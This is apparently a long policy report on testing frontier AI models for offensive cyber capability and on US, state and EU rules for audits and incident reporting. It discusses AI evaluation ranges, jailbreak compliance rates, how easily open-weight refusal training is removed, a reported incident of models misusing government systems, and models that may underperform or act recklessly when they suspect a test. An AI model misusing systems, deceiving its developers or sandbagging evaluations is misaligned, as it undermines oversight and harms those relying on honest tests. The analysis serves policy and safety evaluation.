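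Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to verification. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

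Law firms differ on what the audit will cover. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine models' risks and the measures against them, while Skadden writes that they will check the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. On Skadden's narrower reading, an auditor could approve a company without running any hacking tests, as long as the company had followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework would then pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

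The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The EU's 3% penalty would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales.

### The federal announcement of 9 October

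Executive Order 14409 set up only voluntary tests, but the Trump administration has described incident reporting as mandatory. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force that its models had misused government and other systems. The task force replied that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It added, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

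The statement is probably not legally binding. The task force cited no statute, named no penalty, did not define "incident" and set no deadline in hours or days. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the safety accord of 29 September, which is voluntary.

Companies may well comply anyway. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, and a senior Pentagon official. A developer that hid an incident would risk trouble with a regulator and a major customer. But the statement does not specify whether a minor incident counts or which office to call.

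### An example: a model that can beat a defended network

Suppose an American company with revenue above $500 million has signed the EU's Code. On 1 March 2027, its staff find that an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network that a security team is defending. No real system is affected. The company plans to release the model in Europe and the United States on 1 June.

No law clearly requires a company to tell anyone within a week of its model successfully attacking a test network. The deadlines for reporting incidents do not start, because the attack shows what the model can do but has harmed nobody. The company may take the model to the NSA under the voluntary framework.

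If staff are already using the model inside the company before release, California and Illinois require the developer to send state emergency agencies regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes this duty for Illinois. California's default interval is three months, so the state might learn of the finding as late as the end of May, and only in summary form.

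The other duties depend on the release. Under the Code, the company must have independent evaluators test the model before 1 June, unless it can find none. The Code also exempts models similar to a safe older one, but a model with this new ability would hardly qualify. The company must send its report to the AI Office by 1 June, or about three weeks later if the office accepts an interim version. In the United States, it must publish a report when it releases the model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. If the company cancels the release and never uses the model, it may never have to tell any government what it found.

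Now suppose someone had connected the test network to the internet by mistake, and the model had broken into a real company. If the developer learned of this on 1 March, the Code would require it to report to the AI Office by 6 March, or by 3 March if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer could argue that the research exemption frees it from the underlying legal duty. The US task force would expect the developer to tell it immediately.

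State deadlines would fall on 4 March in New York and Illinois and 16 March in California, but they might not apply. California's list of "critical safety incidents" covers only deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or tampers with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An ordinary theft of data from one company would probably fall below those thresholds.

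### Should testing be mandatory?

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published a plan on 7 October 2026 that called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Six days later, she and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent a milder joint letter to the chair of the task force and the president's science adviser. They asked for faster federal standards, enough money and expertise for CAISI, and more capacity for independent tests at federal laboratories, supplemented by qualified private testers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*). More capacity would help under either a voluntary or a compulsory system, which may be why senators from both parties could agree on it.

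One argument for making testing or reporting mandatory is that voluntary arrangements depend on developers' consent. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI (2026)). Britain's temporary loss of access that autumn supports this argument. A voluntary system also gives an advantage to a developer that skips testing and releases its model sooner. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements. Concern about that advantage may partly explain the lobbying, although a large company can also bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small competitor.

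Third Way's *Check Before Launch* adds an argument that should appeal to developers: without fixed rules, governments still intervene, but unpredictably, and they may treat companies differently for political reasons. The think tank therefore wants a compulsory review of every developer's frontier models before public release.

Opponents worry about cost and delay. A submission on a draft of the EU's Code, published in the German parliament's lobby register (*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*), objected that giving outside evaluators ample time, engineering help and computing power went far beyond existing practice. It also warned that reporting every six months would take safety engineers away from useful research. The final Code kept a six-monthly update for a company's most capable models but waived it for models that have not changed, which partly meets the objection.

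Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and that any federal law should replace state ones. The three state laws are similar enough to weaken this argument somewhat, though their reporting deadlines already differ. Londono objects mainly to having many sets of rules, so a single federal law could require testing and still meet the objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states may add to. The two sides could therefore agree on testing and still block each other's bill.

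A more serious difficulty is deciding what a mandatory test would include. Tasks and budgets written into a law would soon be out of date, but if the law required only "appropriate" testing, companies would choose tests that suited them. A legal pass mark would also raise the unsettled question of how much risk is acceptable.

These problems are stronger objections to a compulsory pass-or-fail test than to a right of access. Under a right of access, a public body could test any frontier model before release with its safeguards off, choose its own methods, and change them as models improve. This would require more testers than most governments have and some protection against leaks. The law would also have to cover unreleased models explicitly, or developers could raise the same objection that the Commission now faces.

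## How are models tested when the developer has signed nothing?

Anyone can test an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for people to download and run. A tester can also buy ordinary access to a model the developer runs on its own servers. CAISI and AISI have used both methods on models from Chinese companies, which are not among the five developers CAISI has named as partners.

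When a tester has the weights, the developer cannot log the tasks, alter the model halfway through or cut off access, and other researchers can later repeat the test on an identical copy. The download does not include the developer's filters and monitoring. The model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers can therefore measure full capability without asking for a special version. The main obstacle is computing power. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is far too large for an ordinary computer, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Buying access to a model avoids the need for that computing power, but it leaves the developer's safeguards in place and lets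 the developer record the test.

These tests usually come after release. The developer of a closed model can respond to a worrying result by tightening its filters, banning users or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and AISI describes this as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot launched both Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, on its own servers and promised to release the weights within 11 or 12 days. Testers could report a danger in that time, but no agreement obliged Moonshot to wait for them. The American framework for reviewing models before release reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

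### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether K3 could write exploits and whether it could attack a network.

For the first part they used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai and until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3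 never reached the final stage, which the American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes' chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each score. With only 41 tasks, a simple calculation gives a score of 32% an uncertainty of up to 14 percentage points either way. The 44-point gap between K3 and the American models is much larger. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain on this evidence alone, although comparing models on identical tasks is somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

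The second part supports that lead. On The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the best closed models had finished it six or seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it is enough to show that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help, once it has access.

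The institutes disabled safeguards on the American models but not on K3, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This is a fair way to compare capability, but it probably overstates the difference for an ordinary attacker, who gets the American models with their safeguards on.

UK AISI and CAISI had good reason to call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 allowed them to run only a selection of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, but had results from several kinds of task for every other model, so K3's estimate has a wider margin of error. Irregular tested its own copy of K3. It was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But it had no confirmed success on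 FrontierCyber, the suite of real software and hardware. Based on these results, Irregular agreed with UK AISI and CAISI in placing K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. Irregular thought K3 was limited more by poor reliability over long tasks than by a lack of knowledge.

K3's general scores would have been a poor guide to these results. On popular benchmarks it came close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, as a possible explanation for the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from American models that refuse to help with attacks, K3 would have learned little about hacking from them.

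### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro in October and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. If Moonshot made the reduction at that stage, the model may have kept much of what K3 had learned about attacks.

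AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed on 8 December and compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. AISI ran it without safeguards, and ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it to customers.

The first range, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the model starts outside the network with no password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model solved the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts.

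It is fair to call these results "comparable", since three successes in ten and two in ten could easily differ by chance. Both models failed on Zero Energy, which adds little to the comparison but does show that K3.1 Pro was well short of OpenAI's Astra models, which had solved that range. A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, so an attacker could afford many failures. As in AISI's earlier ranges, nobody was defending the networks.

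K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. That is compatible with Moonshot's statement, because a developer can weaken a model's hacking skills without teaching it to refuse, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. This approach would have an advantage for an open-weight model, because users can remove refusals quickly but have to find suitable material and retrain the model to restore missing knowledge. Whatever method Moonshot used, K3.1 Pro still performed at least as well as Mythos 5 had in June. Ranges test planning, persistence and the use of ordinary tools, which a model can learn from harmless programming work. The reduction may have affected exploit development more, but AISI did not test that skill. Outsiders also cannot confirm the reduction unless they can compare the model with a version without it.

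### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure the lag, AISI takes a new open-weight model, finds a frontier closed model that did about equally well on the same tests, and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it did this with 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of four months. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

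This estimate describes the best open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even at release. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months, but that figure comes from AISI's internal tests, so readers cannot easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

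The method assumes that equal scores mean equal ability. AISI partly checked this by repeating the comparison with all 96 of its short tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The method also assumes that testers drew out each model's abilities equally well. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them, in which case the true lag is shorter. But the lag is counted from a closed model's release, when its developer may already have had it for months. Organisations that get a closed model before its release therefore have more time to prepare than the lag itself.

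The estimate does not account for price. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Other estimates are similar but depend on what the researchers measured. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises a separate study of offensive cyber tasks that put GLM-5 (the predecessor of GLM-5.2) 5.7 months behind. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but on a combined measure that also covered mathematics, science, abstract reasoning and programming.

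In July it was still unclear whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro largely settled this by reaching the level of Mythos 5, a later model than either, about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, or roughly five months if measured to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI cites an NCSC assessment that open-weight models are likely to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

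### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In its first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

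In December 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. In spring 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI has also published assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, according to NIST.

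CAISI is an American agency, so it has a stake in how Chinese products compare with American ones. When it published its first report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed "American AI dominates". This stake could bias CAISI's results in either direction, because an official who wants to promote American products would prefer low scores for Chinese models, while one who wants to restrict those models would prefer alarmingly high scores. AISI's part in the K3 test helps, but AISI is not entirely neutral either, because it relies on American developers for early access.

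Readers can check some of this in CAISI's methods. For V4 Pro, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science test, which makes it unlikely that a faulty set-up held the model back. It gave all models the same agent software and the same token budget on each benchmark. It also published the statistical model behind its ranking, which treats AI models like students sitting an exam. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the probability that the model solves the task is

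*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI scores ability in points, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus 28, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. Anyone with the individual results could recalculate the ranking using different subject weights.

The choice of benchmarks matters more than the formula. V4 Pro came out about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI says it fixed its selection before it saw the results, which would rule out picking tests that V4 Pro failed. But it changed its main cyber benchmarks between the December and spring reports, and again for K3. There are innocent reasons to do this, such as the need for harder tests, but readers cannot simply follow one cyber score over time. CAISI also used some private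 tasks, which outsiders cannot inspect.

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its first report had found DeepSeek more expensive. If CAISI only wanted to promote American products, it could have left out the later comparison.

Independent replication would be the best check. Researchers in any country can repeat the test of K3, the Chinese model, because ExploitBench and K3's weights are both public. The American results are harder to repeat because the K3 report does not name the models behind the 76.2% average, and the public cannot use those models with their safeguards off.

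## What have the tests found, and how far can the results be relied on?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly defended test network in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models took over a much better protected one in every run they completed. These results are the best public evidence of how fast offensive cyber capability has grown. But AISI ran each model only about ten times on each network, and the networks were simulated, with nobody defending them during the attacks. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that capability has risen than of how these models would do against a well-run company.

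### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). It also made ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step test, completing three and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete attempts, since the other seven averaged about 18 steps.

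AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview could not finish the range, but it got stuck in a section of ordinary IT, so the failure reveals little about how it would perform against industrial systems.

In May, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, which no model had done before. Epoch AI identifies this newer version as the one that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. AISI's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one the partners were already using.

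OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its success rate on expert tasks as 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, then in May reported three of ten.

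GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview on expert tasks means little, because AISI's own figure for Mythos Preview fell by more than that between the two reports, from 73% to 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI sees cyber skills increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, more models will acquire these skills whether or not their developers intend it, though Kimi K3's weak cyber results show that a high general score does not guarantee them.

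Zero Energy was a much harder test than The Last Ones. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and divided the simulated company's network into corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The models started with network access but no login credentials. AISI told them only the goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

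GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, solved it in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours mentioned in headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 warns against comparing that time with the five months AISI spent on the range, because building a test and passing it are different tasks.

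How the models succeeded may matter more than how often. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported AISI's finding that both Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In a range with a planted route, a model can succeed by recognising a familiar kind of weakness. Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find a route its designers did not know about. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest risk category for cybersecurity.

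### What ten or twelve attempts can show

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would win if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

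Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For three successes in ten attempts, the formula gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 61%.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
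| GPT-5.5 (May figure) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap widely, so those 20 runs alone do not establish that the newer version was better. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the two versions were equally good. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower and its higher scores on other benchmarks make a real improvement more likely.

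The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is much harder to put down to chance. A model with a 76% success rate, the bottom of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval, would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing five times in a row. The runs give no reason to think that one Astra model succeeds more often than the other. AISI left out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run, which is reasonable because the model did not cause the fault. Counting it as a failure would widen that model's interval to 65–99%.

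A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. If a model has a 30% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Because the true success rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts could be anywhere from a little over 40% to 99%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is less realistic outside a laboratory. AISI can start each run on a fresh copy of the range, but a failed attack on a real company may alert its staff, who can then block the route it used. The calculation is a better fit for an attacker who tries five similar companies once each.

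These intervals measure only the chance variation between repeated runs on one range. If AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra a thousand times on Zero Energy, it would learn the success rate there precisely, but it would still have tested only one network. To find out how often a model could break into companies in general, AISI would need to test it on many ranges that differ in the ways real networks do.

### Reasons a score may be too low

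AISI says the Zero Energy results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A model may also fail because the testers did not draw out its full ability, and AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

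A small token budget can also make newer and older models look closer in ability than they are, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks one recent model could do reliably from about 40 minutes of expert work to about four hours. Older models gained less.

Testers can check for this problem by plotting the success rate against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound. Mythos Preview's curve on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens.

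Irregular suggests also measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 30% succeed, each success costs about $33. The AI Security Institute and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as the model uses tokens on attempts that are already hopeless. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an attacker who wants to save money, but a government with a valuable target might spend far more.

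### Reasons a score may be too high

Besides lacking a security team, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run network in two other ways. AISI had to switch off some Windows protections because they worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, ordinary users or forgotten old systems, which could have made the attack easier or harder, since a larger network has more ways in but takes more work to explore.

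AISI intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than planned. AISI describes this starting point as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had some access. The 12 successes are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can move through a hardened network, but weak evidence that it can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

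It is still unclear how much difference defenders would make. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that measure this directly by running the same AI attacker on the same network with and without AI defenders, which makes any drop in the attacker's success easier to attribute to the defence. *AgentCyberRange*, published by a Fudan University group in June 2026, reports that frontier models performed inconsistently from run to run, were caught by honeypots (decoy systems that reveal an intruder), and left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure. It concludes that these models were not yet reliable attackers from start to finish. The Astra models have since become very reliable on one range, but AISI did not test whether they can avoid detection.

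In a more realistic test, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own staging environment, a test copy of its systems with the same defences as the live version. AISI reported that every model found something worth fixing. So these models can find weaknesses even in professionally defended systems, though finding a weakness is much easier than completing an attack without being stopped.

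Leaked tasks can also raise scores. AISI has published a description of The Last Ones that later models could have been trained on, although it would help much less than a full solution. A leak probably does not explain the Zero Energy results, because the models solved that range the first time AISI used it.

### When a model suspects a test

Models may notice that a simulated network is not real, for instance because it has no genuine users. A model that suspects this could do badly on purpose, but it could also score higher. It may assume that a solution exists, as one did in The Last Ones, and keep looking for longer than it would on a real network. It may also act more recklessly if it believes that nothing real is at stake.

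Successes are therefore easier to interpret than failures. A model cannot fake taking control of a system, so a legitimate success shows that it has the ability under those conditions, whether or not it identified the exercise as a test. But a success is poor evidence of how quietly or carefully the model would attack a real company.

### How fast does capability double?

AISI tracks progress by the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

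*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

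AISI's estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and other work gives similar figures. METR's results on software tasks, which overlap with cyber skills but are broader, imply 4.2 months. An earlier independent study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found about five months, when the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts six minutes. This agreement is reassuring, but all three estimates measure difficulty by how long tasks take experts, so they would share any error that this introduces. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

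The token budget also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that progress was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months, although AISI based the 60% and 4.7-month figures on different periods. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so progress is less even than a single curve suggests.

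### Why saturated tests make comparison hard

AISI's time horizons depend on a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task of length *L* is

*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* − *β* log₂ *L*)),

where *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which *P* = 0.8, which works out as

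*H* = 2^((*α* − ln 4)/*β*).

To estimate *β*, testers need tasks on which the model starts to fail. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the cap. With so few failures, many curves fit the data almost equally well, and the horizon could lie far beyond the longest task. AISI's later estimate of 14 hours with 50 million tokens is longer than any task it had in May, so the estimate may depend partly on extrapolation.

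A saturated test, on which the best models get nearly every task right, also hides differences between models. Since both Astra models always solved Zero Energy, AISI compared them by time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than 40% of the other model's time and money. Those measures are useful, but they also depend on what OpenAI charges and how fast its servers run.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old software flaws, were described too vaguely to be solved reliably. ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. If the true limit is 65%, a model with a raw score of 50% has solved about 77% of the solvable tasks. Counting complete attacks also can't separate strong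 models from weak ones when no model completes any, which was the case on Cooling Tower until the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it.

### Epoch AI's outside check

People disagreed about Mythos Preview in spring 2026 partly because of benchmark saturation. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's review found that the scores were similar because some testers had used the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because several benchmarks were too easy to separate the models.

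Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from harder tests, including ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges. Both models were clearly ahead of the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain because their intervals overlap.

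Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in the ability to discover flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities in public records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free model use for such work, so the organisations may just have searched harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model was better at this work mainly because it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

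The review is a useful check on Anthropic's claims but only a partial check on AISI, because Epoch AI read the scores from AISI's published charts and added them to its own index without rerunning the tests. A mistake in AISI's ranges would therefore carry over into the index, though the other benchmarks would dilute it. Errors in the scores that developers reported themselves would carry over in the same way.

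### Have real attacks changed?

If models have become much better at attacking networks, criminals' behaviour might eventually show it, but in September 2026 it had not clearly done so. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had released security updates at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. Many used cheap open-weight models or bought access from illegal resellers.

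These attacks look more like The Last Ones, with its weakly defended networks, than like Zero Energy. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless treats the December result as a warning. The lack of more original attacks so far is only weak evidence against AISI's findings, because the Astra models were new, the public could use them only with safeguards on, and victims may not recognise an attack that uses a previously unknown method.

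## How much of a test should be published?

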